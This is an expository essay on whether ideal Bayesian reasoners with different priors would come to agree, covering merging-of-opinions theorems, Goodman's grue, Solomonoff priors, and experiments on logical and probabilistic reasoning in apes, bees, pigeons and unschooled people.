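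Philosophers answered Hacking with bets made at different times. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) gives a version with three wagers that lose two cents in every case. In a slightly different version, an alien gives a probability of 0.5 to hearing a radio signal from Earth by tomorrow, and thinks that if one came, the lights would be 80 per cent likely to be artificial. But after such a signal, it habitually settles on 60 per cent. A bookmaker who knows this sells the alien a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if the lights are artificial, with a refund if no signal comes. The bookmaker also bets the alien 0.10 at even odds that no signal will come.

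- If a signal comes, the alien sells the ticket back for 0.60. It has lost 0.20 on the ticket and won 0.10 on the other bet.
- If no signal comes, it gets its refund and loses the other 0.10.

The alien loses 0.10 either way. But the bookmaker has to know the alien's habit in advance, and could not count on a profit from an alien that changed its mind unpredictably.

These are mild pressures towards reasoning by probabilities, and no limited mind could check all its beliefs for consistency. Ideal reasoners are still worth studying because they are a favourable case for agreement. If two of them can share all their evidence and still disagree, then intelligence and good reasoning alone are not enough to produce agreement.

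### Opinions that merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central theorem about *merging of opinions*, the convergence of two reasoners' predictions as they see more of the same evidence. Its main condition is *absolute continuity*. One prior is absolutely continuous with respect to another if every event with a probability above zero under the first also has a probability above zero under the second. If this holds in both directions, the two reasoners may disagree greatly about how probable events are, but they agree on which events have probability zero.

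Suppose Ann's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Bob's, and both watch the same endless stream of observations and update by Bayes' rule. By the theorem, Ann assigns probability 1 to their opinions merging, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero. If Bob's prior is also absolutely continuous with respect to hers, he too assigns probability 1 to their opinions merging.

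Coin tosses show this happening. Two observers don't know how often a coin lands heads, and each starts with a prior from a family called Beta distributions. An observer with the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) makes predictions as if it had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails:

probability of heads on the next toss = (*a* + heads seen) / (*a* + *b* + tosses seen)

An open-minded observer has the prior Beta(1, 1), and one that strongly expects heads has Beta(50, 1). Their predictions for the next toss are:

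| Evidence so far | Open-minded, Beta(1, 1) | Expects heads, Beta(50, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 heads in 10 tosses | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 300 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.30 | 0.33 |

After ten tosses they would still bet on opposite sides. After a thousand, the fifty imaginary heads hardly matter.

Observers of a coin come to agree about the next toss much sooner than they agree about everything. In QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, a sceptic with the prior Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with Beta(8, 1) watch 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. By the end, their predictions for the next toss are about one percentage point apart, but their probabilities for some event concerning the long-run frequency of heads still differ by 23 percentage points.

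In the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, "certain" means having probability 1 under the reasoners' own priors, which need not guarantee anything about the world. In QuantEcon's coin example, both observers spread their beliefs over every frequency between 0 and 1, so each gives probability zero to the coin's true long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. The theorem therefore does not cover this coin, and the lecture has to use another theorem to show that the observers' opinions merge.

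### When the same news drives reasoners apart

The road to agreement need not be smooth. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two polling experts who are forecasting an election. There are four candidates, two from each party, and each party holds a primary before the general election. With the parties named Red and Blue, the experts' probabilities for each candidate's winning the general election are:

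| Candidate | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Red 2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Blue 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Blue 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The first expert gives Red a 5/12 (42 per cent) chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12 (58 per cent). Both then learn that Red 1 and Blue 1 have won their primaries, and each revises the estimate without making a mistake. The first expert's probability of a Red victory falls to 1/3, because this expert thinks Red has chosen its weaker candidate and Blue its stronger one. The second expert's rises to 2/3, because this expert thinks Red 1 is the strongest candidate of all.

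The experts disagree about what the news means, since the likelihood ratio for a Red victory is 0.7 for the first and about 1.4 for the second. Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence drives two reasoners apart in this way exactly when their likelihood ratios fall on opposite sides of 1. Alien astronomers could easily be in this position. If one species believes that advanced civilisations soon stop using radio and another believes that they use it more and more, a planet with bright lights and no radio signals will look more artificial to the first species and less artificial to the second.

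### Opinions that never merge

More evidence can resolve that kind of disagreement, but only if the priors give some probability to alternatives. Suppose one species is certain that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and another is certain that the chance is 60 per cent. Every finite run of heads and tails is possible under both priors. Yet after a million tosses with 600,000 heads, the first species still gives heads a 50 per cent chance on the next toss. Its prior contained no alternative, so it can only treat the result as an extremely unlikely coincidence.

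Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use bets to explain this kind of disagreement. Suppose that on every toss the 50 per cent species pays 9 for heads and receives 11 for tails. It expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1 per toss. The 60 per cent species takes the other side and expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11, which is also 1. So each is certain that it will come out ahead in the long run, which the other considers impossible. Miller and Sanchirico show how to construct such a series of bets whenever two reasoners keep disagreeing by more than some fixed amount. Lasting disagreement therefore always violates absolute continuity, which proves the Blackwell–Dubins theorem in a new way. This also shows how much the theorem assumes, since its condition requires the reasoners to agree from the start on which long-run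 outcomes are possible.

Many pairs of priors overlap only partly. Suppose a distant laser sends an endless stream of long and short pulses. The Tossers are sure that the pulses are random, with some unknown proportion of long ones. The Readers give a probability of 0.7 to exactly the same view and 0.3 to the pulses spelling out π in binary. Nielsen and Stewart prove that the Readers must then give a probability of 0.7 to the two species' opinions merging and 0.3 to *polarisation*, in which the largest gap between their probabilities approaches 1. If the pulses do spell out π, the Readers will soon predict every pulse correctly, while the Tossers will keep giving roughly even odds on each one.

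The Tossers could avoid this by giving π some probability in advance, but they can't do the same for every endless stream. At most a hundred streams can each have a probability of 1 per cent or more, at most a thousand can have 0.1 per cent or more, and so on, so all the streams with a probability above zero would fit on one numbered list. There are too many endless streams to fit on such a list, so every prior gives most of them a probability of zero. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality cannot require absolute continuity, since nothing determines which other prior a reasoner ought to match. Absolute continuity also doesn't measure how similar two opinions are. It can hold when one reasoner gives an event a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, but it fails if one gives it 0.000001 and the other zero.

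In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), Miller and Sanchirico examine how often the condition should hold between strangers by drawing two priors at random. They prove that under a wide range of ways of drawing them, the two reasoners have no chance of merging, even in their forecasts of the next observation. A prior for a stream of zeros and ones amounts to a forecast of the next digit after every possible record. There are 1,024 possible records of ten digits alone, and Bayes' rule does not require the forecast after one record to resemble the forecast after another. Suppose each forecast gives a one a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, decided by a separate coin toss. Two such reasoners then have an even chance of disagreeing after any record, however long.

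This shows that Bayes' rule does not produce agreement by itself, but it is a poor guide to real species. In the example with coin tosses, a reasoner whose forecasts were unrelated to one another would learn nothing from experience, and it is hard to see how it could find food or build a telescope. Miller and Sanchirico do not suggest that people are like this. They want economists to replace convenient assumptions about priors with realistic ones, ideally drawn from experiments on human behaviour, but nobody can do such experiments on aliens.

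### Emeralds that might be grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from 1955, shows that a prior can be orderly and still very strange. In one version, an emerald is *grue* if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People expect emeralds first examined in 2101 to be green, but a mind that generalised in terms of grue would expect them to be blue.

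Suppose that people give odds of a million to one in favour of "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue", and that aliens give the reverse. Both hypotheses predict that the next emerald will look green, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a billion more emeralds would leave both sets of odds unchanged. Until 2100 the two species will agree about the colour of each emerald they find, but they will disagree as strongly as before about what will happen afterwards.

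The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still applies here, since each side gives the other's hypothesis some probability. When 2100 arrives, a few new emeralds will show which hypothesis is right. But the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and the alien may hold another hypothesis with 2200 in place of 2100.

Goodman argued that "grue" seems to be an artificial word with a date hidden inside it only because we start with "green" and "blue". Let *bleen* mean blue if first examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word with the hidden date.

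Quine suggested a different reply, that natural selection favours creatures whose habits of generalising have worked. This is at least partly right, because selection removes priors that have already led to harmful mistakes. If some birds had expected green leaves to turn poisonous on a certain day in the distant past, and had stopped eating them, they would have starved while their neighbours did well.

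Natural selection cannot directly remove a prior that will cause mistakes only in the future. Suppose that half the members of a species expect emeralds to be green after 2100, half expect them to be blue, and the two kinds are otherwise alike. Until then both kinds act the same way and have the same number of surviving young on average, so selection favours neither. Selection resembles Bayes' rule. If one kind leaves 1.2 young for every 1 that the other leaves, the ratio of their numbers is multiplied by 1.2 in each generation, just as a likelihood ratio of 1.2 multiplies the odds. Both factors are 1 when the two kinds make the same predictions.

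Defenders of the reply can add that a brain has to keep track of the date to think in terms of grue, which takes extra tissue and energy, so natural selection could act against it. But many animals track the seasons anyway, and a creature can benefit from expecting berries to be green until August and red from then on, which is a rule rather like grue. A better defence is that very few mutations would produce a brain with the year 2100 built into it, so such minds should be rare from the start. The case therefore depends on how brains are likely to be built, which we don't know for aliens.

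Selection also acts only on beliefs that affect survival and reproduction. It gives us reason to think that creatures on any planet will expect dropped stones to fall as they always have, but it could not have shaped anyone's opinion about lights on the night side of another world.

### A prior made from short programs

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to choose a prior. He treated hypotheses as computer programs and gave more probability to what shorter programs produce. Imagine a machine that can run any program, and feed it zeros and ones chosen by tossing a coin. The *universal prior* of a string of digits is, roughly, the chance that the machine will print something beginning with that string. A particular program of *n* digits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

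universal prior of a string = sum of 2⁻ⁿ over the programs that print it

where the sum leaves out programs that merely add unnecessary digits to shorter ones that already work.

Suppose we record green emeralds as 0 and blue ones as 1, and the first ten are green. If the program "print zeros forever" takes 10 digits and "print ten zeros, then ones" takes 20, and we ignore all other programs, the odds that the next emerald will be green are 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻²⁰, or 1,024 to 1. This looks like a principled reason to prefer green to grue.

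The length of a program, however, depends on the machine that runs it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the program that switches from zeros to ones can be the shorter of the two on what he calls a "gruesome" machine, whose basic operations suit grue-like patterns. Reversing the lengths reverses the odds, so Solomonoff's method then predicts a blue emerald. Goodman made the same point about words. Minsky's search through the simplest machines faces a similar difficulty, since he too had to choose a way of writing them down.

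Solomonoff's defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less and less as evidence builds up. Any of these machines can imitate any other if it first reads a translating program. Suppose humans use one machine and aliens another, and a translating program of *c* digits lets our machine run programs written for theirs. Every alien program of *n* digits then has an equivalent of *n* + *c* digits on our machine. Our prior for any string is therefore at least 2⁻ᶜ times theirs.

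To see what follows, score each prediction by its *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the reasoner gave to what actually happened. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs 1 bit and 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its successive digits, so the losses add up to −log₂ of the probability of the string. This gives

our total loss ≤ their total loss + *c*

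and the same holds the other way round with a program that translates in the other direction. If *c* is the longer of the two translating programs, the total losses never differ by more than *c* bits, however long the string becomes. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a general version for any predictor that averages the forecasts of others.

This guarantee is strong over a long period but may be useless over a short one. If *c* is 1,000 and the two species predict a million digits, their average losses differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per digit. But one species could treat a thousand yes-or-no questions as coin tosses while the other was certain of the right answer every time, and their total losses would still differ by only 1,000 bits, which the bound allows. The same difference could also come from a single question, such as whether the lights on Earth are artificial,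 if one species gave the true answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the other was certain of it.

The bound also requires us to fix the two machines first. If we fix the evidence and the question instead, we can find a machine to support either answer, though *c* will be larger. Sterkenburg notes that for any given string, we can choose two such priors so that the ratio between the probabilities they assign to it is as large as we like, and that for any two of these priors there are endless strings on which their predictions never converge. A limit on the difference in total loss does not prevent this, because two forecasters can disagree forever if they take turns being right.

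### Agreement or computability

Another problem with universal priors is that no computer can calculate them, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually print a given string and which will run forever without printing it. Researchers usually approximate them, for example by running each program for a limited time.

Neth argues that this response undermines the defence based on long-run agreement. If their users could calculate them exactly, universal priors would satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition, because each gives some probability to everything that the others do. Approximations need not. Neth's argument depends on a construction by Hilary Putnam, who showed how to defeat any predictor that a computer can run:

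1. Ask the predictor how probable it is that the next digit will be 1.
2. If the answer is 1/2 or more, make the next digit 0. Otherwise, make it 1.
3. Show the predictor the new digit and start again.

A computer can produce the resulting string, but the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2, however many digits it has seen. Its prior must therefore have given the complete string a probability of zero. For a predictor that gives each digit a probability of 1/2, for example, the string is an endless row of zeros, and the predictor never learns to expect another zero. A different predictor could easily learn that pattern, but it will fail on some other string.

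Two approximations can therefore rule out different strings, in which case absolute continuity fails and their users have some chance of ending up as far apart as possible. Neth's dilemma is that reasoners can have either the guarantee of long-run agreement or a prior they can calculate, but not both. Neth considers the reply that a reasoner might really *have* a universal prior and use approximations only to report it. He doubts that any physical agent could have a prior that cannot be computed. His doubt seems reasonable, and it would apply to aliens as much as to us, unless nature allows forms of computation that nobody on Earth has discovered.

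Putnam required a universal method of prediction to learn every pattern that a computer could generate and to be one that a computer could carry out. No method can do both, and Sterkenburg thinks we should conclude that there is no universal method, rather than praise one that comes close. He also objects to the advice to treat Solomonoff's prior as an ideal to approximate, because any method that a computer can run counts as an approximation to some universal prior, given a suitable choice of machine.

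That last point weakens the case that a shared preference for simplicity would lead us and aliens to agree. Two species could both prefer the simplest explanation, each by its own measure, and make opposite predictions. Some theorists have looked for a "most natural" machine that every species would start from, so far without a clear result. If one exists, they will have to use physics or evolution to identify it, because mathematics gives no reason to prefer one machine over another.

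### When agreement is guaranteed

For two reasoners who begin with different priors, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees agreement on the following conditions:

- Both update by Bayes' rule.
- Both receive the same evidence and sort it into the same categories.
- The evidence keeps coming, without end.
- Each gives some probability to everything that the other does, including outcomes that only an endless record could settle.

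Ehud Lehrer and Ehud Kalai showed in 1994 that the last condition, absolute continuity, is necessary for one reasoner's opinions to be sure to merge with another's in this strong sense. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, describes the required agreement in another way, for reasoners whose priors a computer can calculate. For such a reasoner, a stream of data is random if it passes every statistical test of a certain kind that a computer could apply. Someone who believes that a coin is fair, for instance, will count a stream of tosses as random only if half are heads in the long run. Zaffora Blando proves that the opinions of two reasoners who agree on which streams are random will merge, under nearly all the standard definitions of randomness. She interprets agreement about randomness as agreement about which large-scale regularities to expect in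 nature.

Weaker forms of agreement can follow from weaker assumptions. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky study a condition weaker than absolute continuity that is enough to bring forecasts of the near future together most of the time. Robert Aumann's well-known 1976 theorem does not require shared evidence. If two people have the same prior, and each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their opinions must be equal. But we cannot assume that aliens would share our prior.

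We cannot use any of these theorems to determine whether two species will agree by a particular date, but a simpler condition works for a single question. Suppose each observer's initial odds in favour of the true hypothesis are at least 1 to *K*, and they agree on the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 100 × *K* will then bring both of them to at least 100 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis. For the two observers of Earth, *K* was a million, so the more doubtful one needed a second clue. With the emeralds, *K* is also a million, but the combined ratio will still be 1 on the last day of 2099.

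## Experiments with animals and across human cultures

The theorems about agreement concern ideal reasoners, who never forget evidence or tire of a problem. Every mind anyone has tested evolved on Earth. These tests can show how much reasoning varies between species and between people raised in different societies.

### A dog at a fork in the road

The Stoic Chrysippus told a story about a dog that chases a rabbit to where the path splits into three. The dog sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It may have reasoned that the rabbit took one of the three paths, but not the first or second, so it must have taken the third. Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, report that Chrysippus eventually preferred a simpler explanation.

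Logicians call the inference "A or B, not A, so B" a *disjunctive syllogism*. Researchers usually look for it in animals with the two-cup task, which the psychologist Josep Call gave to great apes in 2004. An experimenter hides food under one of two upturned cups while a screen blocks the ape's view, then lifts the empty cup and lets the ape choose. Chimpanzees pick the other cup nearly every time. Infants of 17 months can do the task too, according to *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2019), and so can some members of almost every species tested.

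But an animal can pass without any logic. It might avoid a cup it has seen is empty and take whatever is left. Or it might think "maybe A, maybe B", cross off A, and try B because food *might* be there, without realising that food now *must* be there.

Call tested the first possibility with three cups. He hid food in one of two cups behind a barrier, while the third stood in full view, and then showed the apes that one of the pair was empty. Apes that merely avoided empty cups would have chosen at random between the other two, but they preferred the remaining cup of the pair. In another version, apes watched an experimenter put an apple in one cup and a banana in the other, and then saw the apple again outside the cups. They went to the banana's cup, although they had not seen an empty one.

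### Four cups and half a grape

It is harder to rule out that a subject thinks only "maybe A, maybe B". In 2016 the psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey tested children with a four-cup task. The experimenter hid one reward in A or B and another in C or D, then showed that A was empty. B therefore had to contain a reward, while C and D each had an even chance. A child who thought only "maybe B, maybe C, maybe D" would choose B a third of the time. Children aged three and over favoured B.

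Even this result has a simple explanation, which is that lifting A draws attention to its neighbour. Other researchers therefore added trials in which A contains the reward and the experimenter throws the reward away. B must then be empty, so the right choice is one from the other pair. Children do not reliably make this choice until they are five.

In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, Jones and Call (2025) gave both kinds of trial to 19 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans at an English zoo. The table compares their results with those of Engelmann's chimpanzees, which live in a sanctuary in Uganda.

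| | Chose the same pair after an empty cup | Chose the other pair after a full cup |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice | 33% | 67% |
| Chimpanzees in Uganda | 48% | 85% |
| Apes at the English zoo | 40% | 69% |

The apes did a little better than chance, but far worse than a logician would. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that non-deductive explanations fit their results best. In one of these, proposed by Brian Leahy and Carey, apes and very young children make a single guess about where each reward is and treat it as fact. An ape that guessed B and C would then choose between them at random, picking B half the time, which is close to the 48 per cent observed.

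That figure is not decisive, because it also fits an ape that reasons perfectly but chooses poorly. Suppose an ape works out that B is certain to hold food and that C and D each have a probability of 0.5, but it chooses each cup in proportion to its probability. It will then pick B on half of the trials, since 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

A simpler task produced much better results. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) hid a grape under one of two cups and let chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo choose one. Before revealing what was under the chosen cup, they offered half a grape in exchange for it. The nine chimpanzees took the half grape on an average of 11 per cent of trials when they had seen where the grape went, and on 53 per cent when a screen had hidden it. All nine took it more often when they had to guess, so they were not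 treating a guess as a fact. An even chance of a whole grape is worth half a grape on average, so it was reasonable to take the half grape about half the time.

In another experiment, Jones and Call showed the chimpanzees what was in the cup they had not chosen. If it was empty, their own cup had to contain the grape, and they took the half grape only 13 per cent of the time. If it held the grape, they took the half grape 71 per cent of the time. Six of the nine chimpanzees clearly adjusted their choices to what they had seen. An earlier version, with the half grape placed where the unchosen cup had been, had given weaker results, although one chimpanzee, Velu, got all 24 trials right.

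Jones and Call say they cannot tell whether the chimpanzees deduced the answer or only raised and lowered their estimate of the grape's probability. The same problem arises with the best performer among the zoo apes, a five-year-old orangutan. In a version of the four-cup task where apes made both choices themselves, she moved to the other pair on 89 per cent of trials after finding food and on only 8 per cent after finding none. Her choices suggest that she had mastered both halves of "or", but she could have made the same choices by following a rule of switching after a win and staying after a loss.

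To check, Jones and Call added trials in which both pieces of food went into one pair of cups, so that an ape that found the first piece should stay with that pair. The orangutan made some of the mistakes that the win-switch rule would cause. Apes that had distinguished the two kinds of trial in the original task also stopped doing so once the new trials were mixed in. They may never have reasoned logically, or they may have reasoned at first and then fallen back on a rule of thumb when the trials became tedious. Keeping track of two pieces of food among four cups may also have overloaded their memories.

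### Bumblebees and paper strips

*Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* (Martin-Ordas, 2024) adapted the cup tasks for insects, using strips of yellow paper instead of cups and sugar water instead of grapes. Each of three experiments used 30 different bees.

In the first experiment, a bee in a plastic tube could see two strips but reach only one. If that strip had been dipped in plain water, the bee tended to choose the other once it could reach both. In the second, there were three strips, and the sugar was always on one of two neighbouring strips. When the middle strip was plain, the bees chose the other strip in the pair 64 per cent of the time and the strip outside the pair 23 per cent. The third experiment used two pairs, with one sugared strip in each. After a bee had tasted a plain strip, it chose that strip's partner 65 per cent of the time on average. In all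 three experiments, the bees did better than chance on the first trial of this kind, before they could have learned which choice was rewarded.

These results are consistent with reasoning by exclusion, as Martin-Ordas says, but also with two simpler habits. In the second experiment, the bees had already had six trials in which the third strip never carried sugar, so they could have learned to ignore it. In the third, the strips in each pair were 4 millimetres apart and the pairs were 15 millimetres apart, so a bee that tried the nearest alternative would usually have picked the right one. Neither habit explains both results, but a bee could easily have both, since each would be useful among flowers. A version of the third experiment in which the closest strips belonged to different pairs would help to show whether the bees were reasoning by exclusion or choosing the nearest alternative.

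### Chimpanzees that change their minds

The cup tasks test for deduction. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether chimpanzees weigh uncertain evidence as a good norm of inference would require. They ran five experiments at the Ugandan sanctuary, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees.

In the first experiment, a chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box. It then received a clue favouring the other box and chose again. One clue was strong (a view of the food through a window) and the other was weak (a rattle when the experimenter shook the box). The chimpanzees switched boxes much more often when the strong clue came second. An animal that always followed the latest clue, or always kept its first choice, would have switched equally often in either order.

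The second experiment paired the rattle with a trail of food leading to the other box. The rattle was now the stronger clue, and the chimpanzees gave it more weight, so they were not following a fixed rule such as "ignore noises".

The results so far could still come from an animal that notices only the most striking clue and forgets the rest. The data files for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* include a mathematical model of such an animal, which the researchers compared with a model that adds up all the evidence. The third experiment, which helped to distinguish between these models, used three boxes, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with none. The experimenter removed the box with the strong clue before the chimpanzee could choose. Most chimpanzees then chose the box with the weak clue, so they had remembered that clue too.

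In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzees heard a sound from one box, saw food in the other and made a choice. Then the experimenter either shook the first box again or let them hear another piece of food drop into it. By Bayes' rule, a repeated rattle should barely change a chimpanzee's belief about the food, because a box that rattled once will rattle again whatever is inside it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A second drop is new evidence, and the chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds after hearing it than after a repeated rattle. However, a second drop could also mean a bigger meal, which would give an animal a reason to switch even if it did not distinguish new evidence from old.

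In the fifth experiment, the chimpanzees received evidence against a clue they had already acted on. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter took a stone out of it. In the comparison trials, the experimenter took out a leaf, which could not have made the noise. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw an apple through blurry glass, then found it was a picture stuck to a screen. The 22 chimpanzees abandoned their choice more often after seeing the stone or the picture than in trials where the clue still held, and the effect was about as strong for sounds as for sights. Philosophers call such information an *undermining defeater* because it removes a reason for a belief without directly supporting a rival belief.

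*The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) reports that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, thinks many other animals would pass the first two experiments. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in the research, told Live Science (*Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*) that the fifth experiment shows a kind of rationality that the first two do not, because the chimpanzees had to keep track of what their opinion was based on.

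How they did so is less clear. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* points out that even an amoeba responds sensibly to evidence when it follows a chemical trail to food. But Engelmann finds the chimpanzees' behaviour very hard to explain without some kind of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds, agrees, but does not know what form their thoughts take without language. They may think mainly in pictures. If so, a person who heard the stone explanation in words and a chimpanzee that pictured a stone rolling about could follow the same norm by different processes.

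Animals and children that respond to one kind of evidence may not respond to another. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, two-year-old children, dogs and pigs dealt with one informant who always indicated the right place and another who did so only half the time. When both informants later used a new signal, none of the three groups trusted the unreliable one less. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* describes apes and children who went back to check when old and new evidence conflicted. Conflicting physical clues affected the apes more, and disagreement with a companion affected the children more.

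### The same answer by another route

If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Anna is taller than Carl. Psychologists call this *transitive inference*, and *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026) describes how researchers tested it on squirrel monkeys. The monkeys learned four pairs of symbols, one pair at a time. Choosing A over B earned a reward, as did choosing B over C, C over D, and D over E. The researchers then offered B and D together for the first time. Each had been right in one pair and wrong in another, yet the monkeys almost always chose B. Chimpanzees, rats, pigeons and even chicks later did much the same.

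The animals may put the symbols in order, as a person might. But each symbol could also gain some value from the one that beats it. Suppose A has a value of 1 because it always wins, and B, C and D each have a basic value of 0.5 because they win half the time. If each symbol gains a fifth of the value of the one that beats it, B rises to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, C to 0.64 and D to about 0.63. An animal that simply prefers the higher value will then choose B over D without thinking that B beats C and C beats D.

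Huber finds the evidence from pinyon jays more convincing. These birds live in large flocks with a pecking order, and they can judge their rank relative to a stranger by watching it interact with birds they know. An animal that learns rankings by watching others' contests receives no rewards of its own from which to build up values.

Pigeons are a clearer example of reaching the same answer in a different way. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize lies behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door from the other two. The player may then stay or switch. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins two thirds of the time, but most people stay.

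In *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, Herbranson and Schroeder replaced the doors of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys that pigeons could peck for grain. According to Neatorama's *Pigeons Outperform Humans at Monty Hall Dilemma* (2010), the six birds switched on a third of the trials on the first day. After a month they switched almost every time. Students who played repeatedly ended up switching on about two thirds of trials. Switching that often wins (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 of the time, or 56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for always switching.

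In later experiments by other researchers, pigeons did at best slightly better than people, so the headlines about pigeons beating people were premature. In one of these experiments, college students began to switch much sooner than the birds. When switching won 90 per cent of the time, nearly all the people and pigeons learned to switch almost always. The important difference is in how they learned, and *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* attributes the pigeons' success to learning which sequence of pecks brings the most reward, not to working out probabilities.

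Changing the rules would reveal the difference between the two processes. If the host did not know where the prize was and opened an empty door by luck, staying and switching would each win half the time. A mathematician can work that out from a description before playing, but a pigeon would have to play many more rounds to find that switching had lost its advantage.

Reaction times can also show that mental processes differ. People usually take longer to recognise a shape the further it is tilted, as if they were rotating it in their heads. Pigeons take about the same time at every angle. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes the pigeons' process as more efficient and suggests that it reflects a different way of life. A bird looking down at the ground sees objects from all directions, so it has little need to treat one orientation as upright.

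### Morgan's canon

Many of these disputes depend on a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under *Morgan's canon*, researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn this. Tony used to push his head between the railings, happened one day to do so under the latch, and gradually came to lift it on purpose. A visitor who had not seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

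Morgan's canon was a useful check on Victorian writers who collected stories of brilliant pets, and it is still useful. Without it, nobody would have given the orangutan the extra trials that showed it might be following a rule of thumb. But it is hard to say what makes one faculty "lower" than another, and a simple explanation is not always the likelier one. The philosopher Elliott Sober has questioned whether simplicity justifies the canon at all. A researcher who proposes a new habit to explain each experiment, as it is tempting to do with the bumblebee results, may end up with a more complicated theory than one who credits the animal with a single general ability.

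The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that if two closely related species do the same thing in the same circumstances, the simplest evolutionary explanation is that they inherited the same process for doing it. A strict reading of Morgan's canon makes us assume that two processes evolved where one would have been enough. De Waal called the refusal to see human-like traits in animals "anthropodenial", which is close to what Andrews and Huss call anthropectomy. Because his argument depends on close kinship with humans, it is strong for chimpanzees, weaker for pigeons and very weak for bees.

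In a later edition, Morgan added that his canon does not rule out explaining a behavior by a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty. So the canon is best understood as advice about what to test next. It leads to anthropectomy when a researcher concludes that a simpler process produced the behavior just because one could have.

Applying the canon also requires a realistic picture of how people reason. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing animals with an inflated picture of human thought. A chimpanzee that picks the certain cup only half the time looks illogical when judged against a textbook syllogism, but less strange when compared with a student who knows that switching usually wins and still stays on every third round.

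### White bears and rice farmers

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the government was introducing schools and collective farms. He told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Villagers who had never been to school often refused to answer. One said he had seen a black bear and no others, and that each place has its own animals. Another said he would believe an old man who had been there. People with even a little schooling usually said "white" at once.

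Luria concluded that these peasants reasoned well about what they knew from experience but did not draw conclusions from words alone, and that schooling and collective work had changed how people thought. On his account, the ability to reason with syllogisms, including disjunctive ones, comes more from schooling than from human nature.

The American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole interpreted such answers differently after working in Liberia. A Kpelle farmer there was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. Asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man, he replied that he did not know Mr Smith. He explained that he could answer if he knew the man, but since he did not, he could not. The farmer declined to reason about the puzzle, but he did reason about his own knowledge. Scribner pointed out that his refusal is itself an argument from premises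 to a conclusion. For the conclusion to follow strictly, the first premise must be that he could answer *only* if he knew the man.

Scribner found that unschooled people almost always answered correctly when they based their answers on the premises they were given. Their mistakes came from adding or replacing premises. She described the syllogism as a special kind of talk, like a riddle, in which one must accept a stranger's statements without asking whether they are true. Schools teach children to do this, but outside school it can be foolish. A villager questioned by an official from Moscow, for example, had good reason not to make claims about bears he had never seen.

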